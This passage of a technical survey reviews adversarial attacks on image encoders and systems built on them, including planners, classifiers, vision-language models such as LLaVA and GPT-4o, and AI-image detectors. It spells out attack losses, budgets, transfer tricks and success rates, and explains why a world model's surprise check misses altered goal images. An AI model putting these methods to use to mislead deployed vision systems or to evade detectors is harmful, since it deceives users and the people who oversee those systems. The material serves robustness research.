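Sabour and colleagues also tested whether training creates the weakness. They gave Caffenet random weights, either drawn independently or adjusted to be orthonormal (at right angles to one another and of equal length), and repeated the attack. The table gives the average share of the plain distance that remained after the attack.

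| Layer | Weights | 5 levels | 10 levels | 15 levels | 20 levels | 25 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7 | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Second convolutional | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second convolutional | random, orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
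| Second convolutional | random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

At FC7, the orthonormal network was as easy to steer as the trained one. The early layer was somewhat harder to steer without training. (The paper's text gives that gap as at most 10%, but the ratios for orthonormal weights differ by 0.10 to 0.14.) Sabour and colleagues took this as a sign that the architecture may be responsible. Their measure is weak here because a ratio doesn't show how far apart the two representations were to begin with. A random network may give all photographs fairly similar vectors, in which case closing most of the distance between two of them would mean less than in a trained network.

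The attack worked on some handwritten digits and small photographs, but on others it needed a limit so loose that traces of the guide became visible. This fits the argument that small changes add up across an image, since a small picture has far fewer values to change. A second failure is harder to explain. After additional training to recognise photographic styles, Caffenet resisted the attack at FC7, where the optimiser often stopped far from the guide, yet the attack still worked well on the class scores one layer later. The paper suggests that the additional training had distorted FC7 so much that Euclidean distance there was no longer useful to minimise. If so, an attacker who fails with one distance or layer should try another before concluding that the encoder is robust.

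### Face recognition

In face recognition, the distance between representations usually decides the outcome, so measuring at the encoder's output is close to testing the whole system. Rozsa and colleagues used VGG Face, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 people. They chose photographs of 12 celebrities, six of whom were in that collection, and altered each one to match every other person in the collection, making over 31,000 attempts per system. They limited the perturbation only by the pixel range, but counted an attempt as a failure if it took more than 500 steps.

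Every attack succeeded against the two systems that compare representations, one by Euclidean distance and the other by cosine distance. Against the complete VGG Face classifier, about 98.3% of attacks aimed at the representation succeeded, as did 98.4% of those aimed at the label. The failures mostly involved the same targets whichever photograph the attack started from, and Rozsa and colleagues suspect that those people are hard for the classifier to recognise anyway. The changes, judged by a measure of visual similarity, were smallest for the cosine system, which was also the more accurate of the two comparison systems on ordinary photographs.

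They concluded that systems built on representations are easier to attack than complete classifiers. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the two kinds of system had different criteria for success. An image fooled the classifier only if it scored higher for the target than for all 2,621 other people, whereas it fooled a distance-based system if it passed a threshold with a false-match rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, an ordinary photograph of a stranger would match two or three people in the collection on average. The cosine system's threshold allowed an angle of about 32 degrees between the photograph's vector and the stored one, which is far from an exact match.

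### Pictures decoded from the representation

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a short vector and decodes it again, so the result of an attack is visible. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) imagined a sender who uses a VAE to save bandwidth. An attacker persuades the sender to transmit a harmless picture, and the receiver's decoder produces a different picture that the attacker chose.

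The attacks targeted VAEs and VAE-GANs, a variant trained with a second network that judges how realistic the decoded images are. The main method minimised the distance to a target vector plus a penalty on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. It used 1,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, and no projection. On handwritten digits, the target was the average of the vectors for all images of zeros, and almost every attacked digit decoded to a zero. On photographs of house numbers, the target was one picture of a zero, and about 85 of 100 decoded images were convincing zeros.

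Kos and colleagues compared this attack on the vector with an attack on the decoded picture, which requires running the decoder at every step. The two worked equally well on handwritten digits. On house numbers, however, only about 5 of 100 decoded images could pass for zeros when the attack aimed at the picture, and that attack took nearly four times as long. On photographs of faces, the attack on the picture did slightly better than the attack on the vector. Computing gradients through more of the system therefore does not always help, perhaps because the decoder makes the search harder.

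The perturbations were not always small. On handwritten digits, the typical change was about 0.1 per pixel, or 27 levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Kos and colleagues show 12 attacked house numbers, of which two also look like zeros to a person and two more look like either digit depending on where the person looks. Some of the reported success may therefore come from images that had come to show a different digit. Using a penalty also caused trouble for their untargeted attack, which tried to move the vector as far as possible from its original value. The distance could keep growing, so the attack usually produced no sensible image.

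They also trained a classifier on the encoder's vectors and attacked the label it assigned. The classifier labeled every attacked digit as a zero, or whichever digit was the target, but the decoder often produced something else from the same vector. When the target was 4, most of the decoded pictures looked like a 5.

### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3

Similar experiments on recent encoders often use a caption as the target. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) altered images and sounds so that ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes sound, gave them representations close to that of a chosen input of another kind. According to Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, an independent classifier in that work recognised the target in none of the attacked images, but in 64% of the pictures that a generator made from their representations.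 As with the VAEs, the representation had changed to the target while the image still showed something else.

Yang and Zhou examined this difference in CLIP and in SigLIP, a similar encoder trained with a different objective. They moved photographs toward the caption of another class and away from their own, using 20 steps of Adam with an ℓ∞ projection after each. A separate classifier, trained on labels instead of captions, measured the evidence of the target in each image. For comparison, blending a photograph equally with a real picture of the target raised this classifier's evidence score by about 5.

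| Encoder | Budget | Cosine similarity to the caption | Evidence score | Target among the classifier's top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.3% |
| CLIP | 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| CLIP | 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| SigLIP | 4/255 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.0% |
| SigLIP | 16/255 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.0% |
| SigLIP | 64/255 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |

Across images, CLIP's similarity score between image and caption did not predict the evidence score, whereas on adversarially trained versions of CLIP the two rose together. At 64/255, a stronger search with 100 steps of PGD raised CLIP's similarity score from 0.49 to 0.63, but the evidence score fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Yang and Zhou object to papers that treat a rise in the attacked encoder's own similarity score as proof that the image now has the target's meaning. However, this mismatch is not a problem for someone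 attacking a system that uses CLIP, who benefits if nobody else can find the target in the image.

In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white square instead of a photograph. They changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time and kept the change if it brought the representation closer to the target. This method uses only the similarity score, so it is not PGD, and it does not keep to a small ℓ∞ budget. After 50,000 attempted changes, fewer than 1% of the values had been altered and the images were still almost blank. On an open version of CLIP, the chosen caption was the closest of 1,000 captions to the image in 94.1% of cases. The average similarity was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the subject.

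They repeated the experiment on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. The target was the average representation of 50 photographs of one class, and in 85.8% of cases it ranked first among 1,000 such averages in similarity to the attacked image. The weakness therefore does not depend on training with text. When Gupta and colleagues blended an almost blank image with a real photograph of the target, the blend's similarity to the target often fell sharply before rising again, although both images were close to the target on their own. Different image features had placed the two images in the same part of the representation space.

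### When a classifier uses the representation

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, came closest to repeating the original experiment with PGD. They moved the representations of medical images toward those of images with a different diagnosis. They used the gradient itself instead of its sign, and clipped every colour value to stay within the budget after each step. They then passed the resulting representation to the classifier that normally uses it, and counted the attack as a success if the classifier gave the target image's true label.

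| Images | Average cosine similarity to the target | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, five grades of disease | 0.84 | 81.3% | 74–76% |
| Retinas, healthy or diseased | 0.77 | 87.2% | 73–74% |
| Blood cells | 0.93 | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| Skin lesions | 0.87 | 74.3% | 73.5% |

Shams and colleagues blame the failures mainly on the classifier's own errors, which is partly right. With an exact match, the classifier would treat the attacked image just like the target image, which it also sometimes mislabels, so the success rate could hardly exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy. But for the healthy-or-diseased retinas, success was about 13 points below that accuracy, and the average similarity was 0.77, which is not the close match the paper reports in all cases. Raising the budget on the retina images from 0.02 to 0.10 of the brightness range barely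 changed the success rates, so the budget probably did not limit the attack.

The share of attacked images that kept their original label and the share that received the target's label add up to 103% for blood cells and 125% for skin lesions. This is impossible if every target's label differed from the original image's label and both figures come from the same images. The reported image quality for blood cells corresponds to a typical change of about 0.4 of a brightness level. The published algorithm does not round to whole levels, and rounding might undo much of a perturbation that small.

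Even a much closer match would not prove that a later component gives a wrong answer. Suppose the representations of the source and the guide are 10 units apart, but a later component uses only one direction, along which they differ by 1 unit. An attack that leaves 12% of the distance, like the one on FC7 with a limit of 10 levels, ends 1.2 units from the guide. If that remaining distance includes the full unit along the direction the component uses, the component receives the same value as it did from the original image and gives the same answer.

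## Experiments on systems built around a known encoder

In most of the following experiments, the attacker has encoder-only access, and success depends on what the complete system does with the altered image.

### A false goal for a planner

LeWorldModel plans by trial and error. Its planner starts with 300 random sequences of actions. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representation that each sequence would lead to, and the planner scores a sequence $a$ by the squared distance from this predicted vector $\hat z(a)$ to the vector of the goal image:

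$$C(a)=\|\hat z(a)-E(x_{\text{goal}})\|_2^2 .$$

The planner then draws new sequences similar to the best ones, for 30 rounds in all. It starts to carry out the best plan and replans as new camera frames arrive. An attacker who controls the goal image's vector can choose the planner's goal.

Bhosikar and colleagues tested this attack mainly on Push-T, in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. An episode succeeds if the block ends within about 9 pixels and 20 degrees of its goal. The target representation came from an edited scene with the block in a different place. Each attack took 100 ordinary steps of ε/10 and 20 one-level steps. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and a way to render the edited scene, but not the predictor or the planner.

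An attack took about half a second on one graphics card, and most of that time was unnecessary, because 20 ordinary steps and 5 one-level steps were nearly as effective. An attack with 5 of each was clearly weaker. At 4/255, those ten steps can move a colour value by at most 7 levels, while its allowed interval is 8 levels wide.

The block was a good object to move because shifting it by one pixel changes the representation about three times as much as shifting the agent by one pixel. When Bhosikar and colleagues copied only the block's position and angle from one scene into another, the change reproduced 99% of the squared distance between the two scenes. However, the direction in which the representation moves depends on where the block is. After a 32-pixel shift, the change has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 to the direction of a tiny shift. No single fixed change to the encoder's output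 would therefore move the block in every scene, but PGD doesn't need one because it searches separately for each image.

Bhosikar and colleagues measured success independently of the loss by training a small separate network, the probe, to predict the positions of the block and agent from the representation. They trained it on about 20,000 unaltered scenes, and its median error for the block's position was 1.2 pixels. The attack never used the probe. They counted the probe as fooled if its prediction was closer to the false position (or angle) than to the true one. The table gives these results alongside the planner's success over 300 episodes when only the goal image was altered.

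| Change to the block | Probe fooled, 4/255 | Probe fooled, 8/255 | Planner succeeds, 4/255 | Planner succeeds, 8/255 | Planner succeeds, clean image of the false goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 17 pixels | 73% | 98% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Moved 35 pixels | 24% | 90% | 25.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Rotated 45 degrees | 81% | 95% | 32.0% | 25.3% | 28.0% |

The planner succeeded 87.0% of the time with the unaltered goal image and 87.7% with random noise of 8/255. The last column gives the results when the planner receives an ordinary picture of the false goal, which is what a perfect match would produce. At 8/255, the attack came within a few points of those results in all three cases.

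Bhosikar and colleagues summarise the results at 4/255 as fooling the probe in 73–95% of scenes, for any position the attacker chooses. The 24% for a 35-pixel shift is far below that range. The attack was also less selective at 35 pixels, since the probe's reading of the agent's position drifted by 16 pixels, compared with 6 for the smaller shift. Yet the planner did worse with the 35-pixel target than with the 17-pixel one. To fool the probe, the attack has to move its reading more than half of the 35 pixels. An error of about 9 pixels in the goal is enough to make the planner miss, so an attack can stop well short of its target and still ruin the task.

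Making the planner fail is also easier than making it do what the attacker wants. At 8/255 with the 17-pixel target, the block ended nearer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes. In one set of 50 episodes at 4/255, success fell from 94% to 30%, so the attack turned at least 32 successes into failures. The block met the stricter test of stopping within the usual distance of the false goal in only 15 of these.

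The same method works on the live camera images, where it makes the planner misjudge the block's current position. The planner's success rate fell to 35.3% at 4/255 and 25.3% at 8/255. The attacker has to alter a frame every time the planner replans, but only has to alter the goal image once, before the episode begins.

### Why the damage varied between tasks

Bhosikar and colleagues repeated the attack on the goal image in three other tasks. The false goal moved the agent in Two-Room, a jointed arm in Reacher, and, in Cube, a cube that a robot has to place.

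| Task | Clean goal | 4/255 | 8/255 | Clean image of the false goal | Squared distance closed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 97% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 86% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 82% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 97% |

The last column gives the share of squared distance closed, so a value of 97% leaves about 17% of the unsquared distance. In Two-Room, the attack closed a larger share at 4/255 (91%) than at 8/255. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the search at 8/255 must have missed better images.

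On Cube, the attack matched its target as closely as on Push-T, but the planner's success rate fell by only 17 percentage points. In 73.2% of the Cube episodes, the cube started close enough to its goal that a planner could succeed by leaving it alone. In the other 67 episodes, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time even without an attack, which left little room for it to do worse. The attack lowered this to 28.4%, but with so few episodes, the confidence interval for the drop includes zero. Most of the evidence of harm on Cube comes from the episodes that began at the goal, where success fell from 81.4% to 62.3%, presumably because the false goal led the robot to move a cube that was already in place.

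In the Reacher experiments, re-rendering the goal image with the arm in the correct position but the floor pattern misplaced lowered the planner's success from 56.0% to 27.3% without any attack. Comparing only the original goal with a re-rendered false one would have made the false arm position seem responsible for a drop that came mostly from the floor. Re-rendering also made the attack look weaker, since PGD closed 60% of the squared distance between two re-rendered images but 82% between two real frames.

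### Why the surprise score misses the goal image

LeWorldModel has one built-in check that could reveal an attack while it is running. After each action, software can compare the representation that the predictor expected with the one the encoder computes from the next camera frame:

$$\text{surprise}=\|\hat z_{t+1}-E(x_{t+1})\|_2^2 .$$

A large surprise score suggests that something impossible has happened, such as an object jumping across the scene. Computing the score requires a prediction, and the predictor only predicts what follows from the current frame and the chosen action. The user supplies the goal image separately, so the system never computes a surprise score for it, however strange its representation.

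The check is more useful for camera frames. When Bhosikar and colleagues altered a single frame at 4/255, surprise rose 70-fold, and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean clips caught every attack. When they altered all the frames so that the block appeared consistently displaced, surprise rose only about fivefold, and the same threshold caught 57% of attacks. A consistent displacement produces a sequence of representations that the model's predictor can largely predict. Comparing the goal image with the first camera frame might catch an altered goal, but they did not test this.

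### Any classifier built on the encoder

The attack on LeWorldModel was designed for a particular planner. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who downloads a public encoder without knowing what other people will build with it. The attacker picks one picture, the threat image $x_t$, and tries to give every other picture the same representation as $x_t$. If this works, any classifier that uses the encoder should label them all as it labels the threat image.

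They did not run PGD on each picture. They trained a second network, $G$, that takes a picture and produces a perturbation for it in one pass. Its training loss is

$$2\,\|E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\|_2+\|G(x)\|_2 ,$$

where the second term discourages visible changes. Training takes many gradient steps, but afterwards the attacker can alter a new picture without computing any gradients.

The main test used ten small encoders that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. Lei and colleagues trained classifiers on top of these encoders for three ten-class image datasets, then measured how often the classifiers gave altered images the threat image's label. The table gives averages over the ten encoders.

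| Pictures used to train $G$ | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL-10 classifier | Animals-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

These rates include the pictures that already belonged to the threat image's class, between 6% and 10% of each collection. The lowest average was 60.8%, with rates for individual encoders ranging from 21% to 98%. The same encoders were much easier to attack when $G$ had trained on animal pictures, so the low rates are mostly due to the generator handling unfamiliar pictures poorly. An attacker who runs PGD separately on each image would not have that problem.

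The altered pictures also worked when the user retrained the encoder along with the classifier. The average success rate was above 99% for five of the six encoders and 84% for the sixth. On CLIP it ranged from 68% to 100%, depending on the collections. In an image-search test, where the attack succeeds if the search returns pictures from the threat image's class, the average success rates ranged from 80% to 99.9%. One attack on the encoder therefore worked against different kinds of software, as expected from the argument about an exact match.

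Lei and colleagues clip each perturbation to a budget ε but do not state its value. When they removed the term that discourages visible changes, the images looked clearly different from the originals, so ε cannot have been very small. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with results at ε = 4/255. They also describe the attack as the first targeted one on pre-trained encoders, although Sabour and colleagues had pursued the same aim with feature adversaries ten years earlier. The newer work adds the generator and a much wider test of later components.

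A single perturbation shared by all pictures succeeded only 9% of the time on animal pictures, averaged over seven encoders, while separate perturbations from $G$ succeeded almost every time. When cosine distance replaced Euclidean distance, the attack's success rate still reached 100% on some encoders but fell to 0% on others. A rate of 0% is worse than with no attack, because even pictures from the threat image's own class then received other labels.

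### Vision-language models

Vision-language models give the attacker a wider range of tasks to disrupt with one image. *VEAttack* describes an untargeted attack on the version of CLIP that many of them contain. It uses PGD to make the vector of each patch point away from its original direction, by minimising

$$\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\cos\big(E_p(x+\delta),\,E_p(x)\big)$$

over 100 steps of one brightness level each. The attack uses neither the user's question nor the correct answer.

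The paper argues briefly that the damage should get past the adapter that connects CLIP to the language model. If the adapter is a matrix $W$ and the attack changes the patch vectors by $\Delta$, the language model's input changes by at least $\sigma_{\min}\|\Delta\|$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. As long as this factor is not zero, the adapter cannot remove the change. The guarantee is weak if the factor is tiny, and it covers only linear adapters. It also does not predict what the language model will do with the altered input, which has to be tested by experiment.

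*PA-Attack* addresses a weakness of simply pushing vectors away from where they started. Such a search tends to put most of its effort into a few patches, so the model may lose one object in the picture and still describe the rest correctly. PA-Attack therefore adds a destination:

1. Encode 3,000 photographs and sort their representations into 20 groups of similar ones.
2. Average each group, patch by patch, to get 20 prototypes.
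3. For the image under attack, choose the prototype with the lowest cosine similarity to its representation.
4. Take 50 PGD steps that push each patch vector away from its original direction and toward the prototype, with most weight on the patches that contribute most to CLIP's summary of the image.
5. Recompute the weights, because the perturbation has changed which patches contribute most, and take another 100 steps.

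With $q$ for the prototype and $w_p$ for the weight of patch $p$, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_p\Big[\cos\big(E_p(x+\delta),\,q_p\big)-\cos\big(E_p(x+\delta),\,E_p(x)\big)\Big].$$

The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reverse both aims if taken literally. The prototype is a target representation used only to give the search a direction that affects the whole image. The attacker does not want the model to describe anything in particular.

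Both attacks used the same tasks and budgets. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, based on 500 images per task. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image.

| Task | Unaltered | *VEAttack*, 2/255 | *VEAttack*, 4/255 | *PA-Attack*, 2/255 | *PA-Attack*, 4/255 |
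|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images (accuracy) | 37.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy) | 74.5 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| POPE (F1 score) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

Captions became almost useless at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget common in classifier experiments. Answers to general questions degraded less, probably because a model can guess many of them from the question's wording. *VEAttack* offers some evidence for this explanation. The language model gave less attention to the image when answering questions than when writing captions (0.08 against 0.10 on average) and more to the user's text (0.47 against 0.35).

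F1 scores as low as 30 on POPE suggest that the model mostly denies seeing objects that are in the picture. *VEAttack* instead interprets the results as a sign that the model hallucinates more, meaning that it reports objects that are not there. The F1 score rewards correct "yes" answers. On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model that ignored the picture would score 50 by saying "yes" half the time and 67 by always saying "yes". It would score 30 by saying "yes" to about a fifth of the questions.

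*VEAttack*'s effect depended heavily on which part of the encoder's output it attacked. At 4/255, attacking the patch vectors lowered the caption score to 7.1, while attacking only CLIP's single summary vector, which LLaVA's language model does not receive, lowered it to 25.5. Attacking both gave 10.5, which was less effective than attacking the patches alone. The choice of distance mattered even more, since the score fell only to 39.6 with Euclidean distance. Lei and colleagues found the opposite for their targeted attack, but the two results are compatible. An untargeted attack can increase Euclidean distance by greatly changing a few large components, which may do little to the language model, while a targeted attack that matches only the direction can leave the vector with the wrong length.

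The encoder-only attack is somewhat weaker than attacks through the entire model when the task is known. The strongest white-box attack in *VEAttack*'s comparison reduced the COCO caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero, while *VEAttack* reduced them to 7.1 and 10.1. But the white-box attack would have taken an estimated 42 hours on the full COCO test set, against 8.5 for *VEAttack*, and the attacker would have needed to repeat it for each task. White-box perturbations made for captioning did little damage to question answering, and vice versa.

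*PA-Attack* at 4/255 lowered scores across the five tasks by an average of 79.0% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, 79.8% on the 13-billion-parameter version and 66.4% on OpenFlamingo, which also uses CLIP. *VEAttack* lowered them by 71.2%, 72.4% and 61.5%. Part of the difference arises because *PA-Attack* takes 150 steps and *VEAttack* takes 100. On TextVQA, extending the plain attack to 150 steps raised the reduction from 72.8% to 77.9%, and the complete method reached 86.3%.

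The prototype's distance seems to matter less than the paper's explanation suggests, since any broad average of images gives most of the benefit. Averaged over three tasks, the method reduced scores by 82.9% with the most distant prototype, 81.6% with the nearest one and 81.8% with the average of all the photographs. Using the single most similar photograph reduced scores by only 61.4%, because moving toward it conflicts with moving away from the original. Prototypes made from scanned documents worked almost as well as those made from ordinary photographs.

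The attack is more clearly limited when the language model can answer without the image. In an example from the supplement to *PA-Attack*, a user shows the model an attacked photograph and asks what colour the zebras on the grass are. The model correctly answers black and white. The question mentions the zebras, and the language model can supply their colour from its training. The paper gives only this example and does not measure how often the attack fails this way, but such failures should be common when the question gives away most of the answer.

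Newer models also held up better. The supplement reports tests on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, both with 8 billion parameters, using 300 steps and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on questions about real-world scenes fell from 73.3% to 57.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 62.5% to 43.4% for InternVL2. Qwen3-VL's score for locating objects fell much further, from 35.5 to 9.8. The average reduction across the four tests was 38.0%, less than half the reduction on LLaVA, where the attack used half the budget. However, the tasks differ, and a model that can guess more of the answers will appear more robust regardless of how the attack affected its encoder.

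### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors use an image generator's own autoencoder, like the one in Stable Diffusion, to recognise that generator's pictures. They encode and decode a picture, then measure how much it has changed. A generated picture usually changes little because it came out of that decoder, while a photograph loses more detail. The detector labels a picture as generated if the change is small, and needs no training of its own.

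This design gives the attacker encoder access almost automatically, because anyone who makes pictures with an open model already has its autoencoder. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, used PGD to make generated pictures harder to reconstruct. Their attack is untargeted: the code may end up anywhere, provided that the decoder does badly with it. They tried two losses, both of which the attacker maximises:

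- the distance between the codes of the original and the altered picture, which needs only the encoder;
- the visual difference between the altered picture and its reconstruction, which needs the decoder too.

The attack took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, and the same altered pictures were tested on three detectors that had not been used to compute it. The test set contained 300 generated pictures from three generators and 100 real photographs, and only the generated pictures were altered. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real photograph as more genuine than a randomly chosen generated picture. Guessing gives 0.5. With a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below, so they did no better than guessing and sometimes rated the generated pictures as more genuine. Lightly compressing the altered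 pictures helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression made them worse at judging any picture.

The loss that includes the decoder was stronger than the encoder-only loss. Kos and colleagues found instead, on house numbers, that aiming at the decoded picture worked much worse than aiming at the code. They wanted the decoder to produce one particular picture, whereas here any bad reconstruction will do, and the loss that includes the decoder measures exactly what the detectors measure. This loss also changed the pictures more by LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference, with a value of 0.38 at 3/255 compared with 0.24 for the encoder-only loss. Because the attack follows gradients through LPIPS, the higher value may exaggerate how visible the changes are to a person.

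One of the detectors, RDD, has an optional second score that gave some protection. It adds noise to the picture's code and checks how well the generator's denoising network, which normally turns noise into codes, can restore the code. In a test on 100 pictures, this score was close to guessing for the smallest perturbations but became more accurate as the perturbation grew. It weakened the encoder-only attack considerably and the other attack only a little. An untargeted attack tends to push the code away from those of ordinary pictures, which makes it easier for this kind of check to detect. Demchenko and colleagues did not include the second score in the attack's loss, so an attacker who knew about it might be able to defeat it as well.

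## Transfer experiments on models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who cannot access a system's encoder can run PGD on a surrogate encoder and hope the resulting image transfers. In all tests of this idea, researchers attack one or more public encoders, send the finished image to a different model (the victim), ask it for a caption or an answer, and judge the reply. They never compute a gradient through the victim.

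*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into two steps. The perturbation must change the output of an encoder it was not made for, and that change must then alter what the victim's language model writes. Only the second step is in doubt when the attacker can inspect the victim's encoder but not its language model. Forcing a chosen output is harder than just changing the output. For example, other networks misclassified 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues made, but usually not as the guide's class.

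### Why a match on one encoder can fail on another

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proposed a geometric explanation for transfer between classifiers. They estimated that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and argued that spaces with more dimensions are more likely to overlap between models. They also constructed cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer.

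A rough calculation gives a sense of how much strength an attack on an encoder loses. Let $a$ be the gradient that moves the surrogate's representation toward the target, and $b$ the corresponding gradient in the victim. Changing every colour value by ε according to the signs of $a$ moves the victim's representation toward its own version of the target by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i b_i\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i).$$

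If the entries of $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed around zero with correlation $c$, this is a fraction $c$ of the distance $\epsilon\|b\|_1$ that an attacker with the victim's weights could move the representation. With $c=0.1$, the perturbation moves the victim's representation a tenth as far as a direct attack would. That is still about 54 times as far as random noise would move it on a 224-by-224 image, which may be enough to cause an error but not to reach a target. The attacker would need ten times the perturbation budget to match the direct attack.

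Extra PGD steps don't necessarily improve transfer. Once the surrogate's vector is close to the target, the remaining error may depend on details specific to the surrogate, in which case removing it doesn't move the victim's vector closer to the target.

An ensemble of surrogates is the usual remedy. The attacker averages the loss over $M$ encoders, so each step follows the average of their gradients. Suppose every encoder's gradient is the sum of a part common to all and an independent part of its own, so that any two have correlation $c$. The average then has a correlation with the victim's gradient of

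$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)/M}}.$$

For $c=0.1$, this rises from 0.10 with one surrogate to 0.16 with three and 0.22 with eight, and never exceeds 0.32. Real ensembles probably gain less, because several versions of CLIP may share a lot that the victim lacks.

Random crops have a similar effect with a single encoder. If the attacker crops and enlarges the image differently at every step, a fine pattern that works only in one position on the surrogate's patch grid stops being useful. This matters because the victim may resize or divide the image in ways the attacker doesn't know. Using several target images reduces the influence of any one photograph's background on the target.

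### AttackVLM and M-Attack

AttackVLM, which Yunqing Zhao, Tianyu Pang and colleagues published in 2023, is the baseline for most of this work. One version pushes the image's vector toward the vector of a sentence that the victim should produce. The other pushes it toward the vector of an image generated from that sentence. Both match a single vector for the whole picture, usually with ε = 8/255. The standard measure of success is the similarity between the victim's caption and the target sentence, computed with CLIP's text encoders.

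Li, Zhao and colleagues tested AttackVLM on commercial models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (NeurIPS 2025). AttackVLM succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time. Failed perturbations tended to look like uniform noise with no recognisable detail, and the researchers concluded that the commercial models either ignored or misinterpreted them.

Their own method, M-Attack, takes a new random crop $\kappa$ of the altered picture at each step, enlarges it to full size, and compares it with the target picture $x'$ or a crop of it, $\kappa'(x')$. It maximises the average cosine similarity over the surrogates:

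$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(E_m(\kappa(x+\delta)),\,E_m(\kappa'(x'))\big).$$

Because the attack may use any crop, each large part of the image has to resemble the target by itself, and the perturbation starts to contain recognisable shapes. Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP, a perturbation budget of 16/255, 300 steps and 100 images. They report success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

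They also compared ways of matching the two pictures, and the one that brought the whole-image vectors closest together on the surrogates transferred worst. So the share of distance closed, a reasonable measure of an attack on a known encoder, can be misleading when the victim uses a different encoder.

Later attacks keep this framework and change the loss or the surrogates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) adds two encoders outside the CLIP family to the three in M-Attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) argues that one vector per image leaves out the structure of the image's patches, so it matches groups of patches instead. It gives less weight to groups that have no good counterpart in the target.

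### Attacking the adapter as well

An attack can also match a target at the adapter between the encoder and the language model. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Q-Former, an adapter that condenses the encoder's output into 32 vectors. Developers train the Q-Former in two stages, and only the second involves a language model. The attack uses a copy from after the first stage so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any particular language model.

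At that stage, the Q-Former has learned three tasks that relate pictures to text, and the attack turns each into a loss. It pushes the most similar of the 32 vectors toward the target sentence, makes the Q-Former's own text decoder likely to write that sentence, and makes its matching test classify the sentence as a description of the image. When the attack aims to change the whole caption, three-quarters of the total weight goes to an ordinary encoder loss. Cao and colleagues used 200 steps and ε = 8/255.

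The experiment measured the similarity between each caption and its target sentence for 1,000 photographs. Even unrelated sentences score well above zero, so the other columns of results need to be compared with the first.

| Victim | Unaltered image | AttackVLM with a drawn target | Q-Former attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.476 | 0.767 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 0.447 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
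| LLaVA-NeXT, 72 billion parameters | 0.430 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

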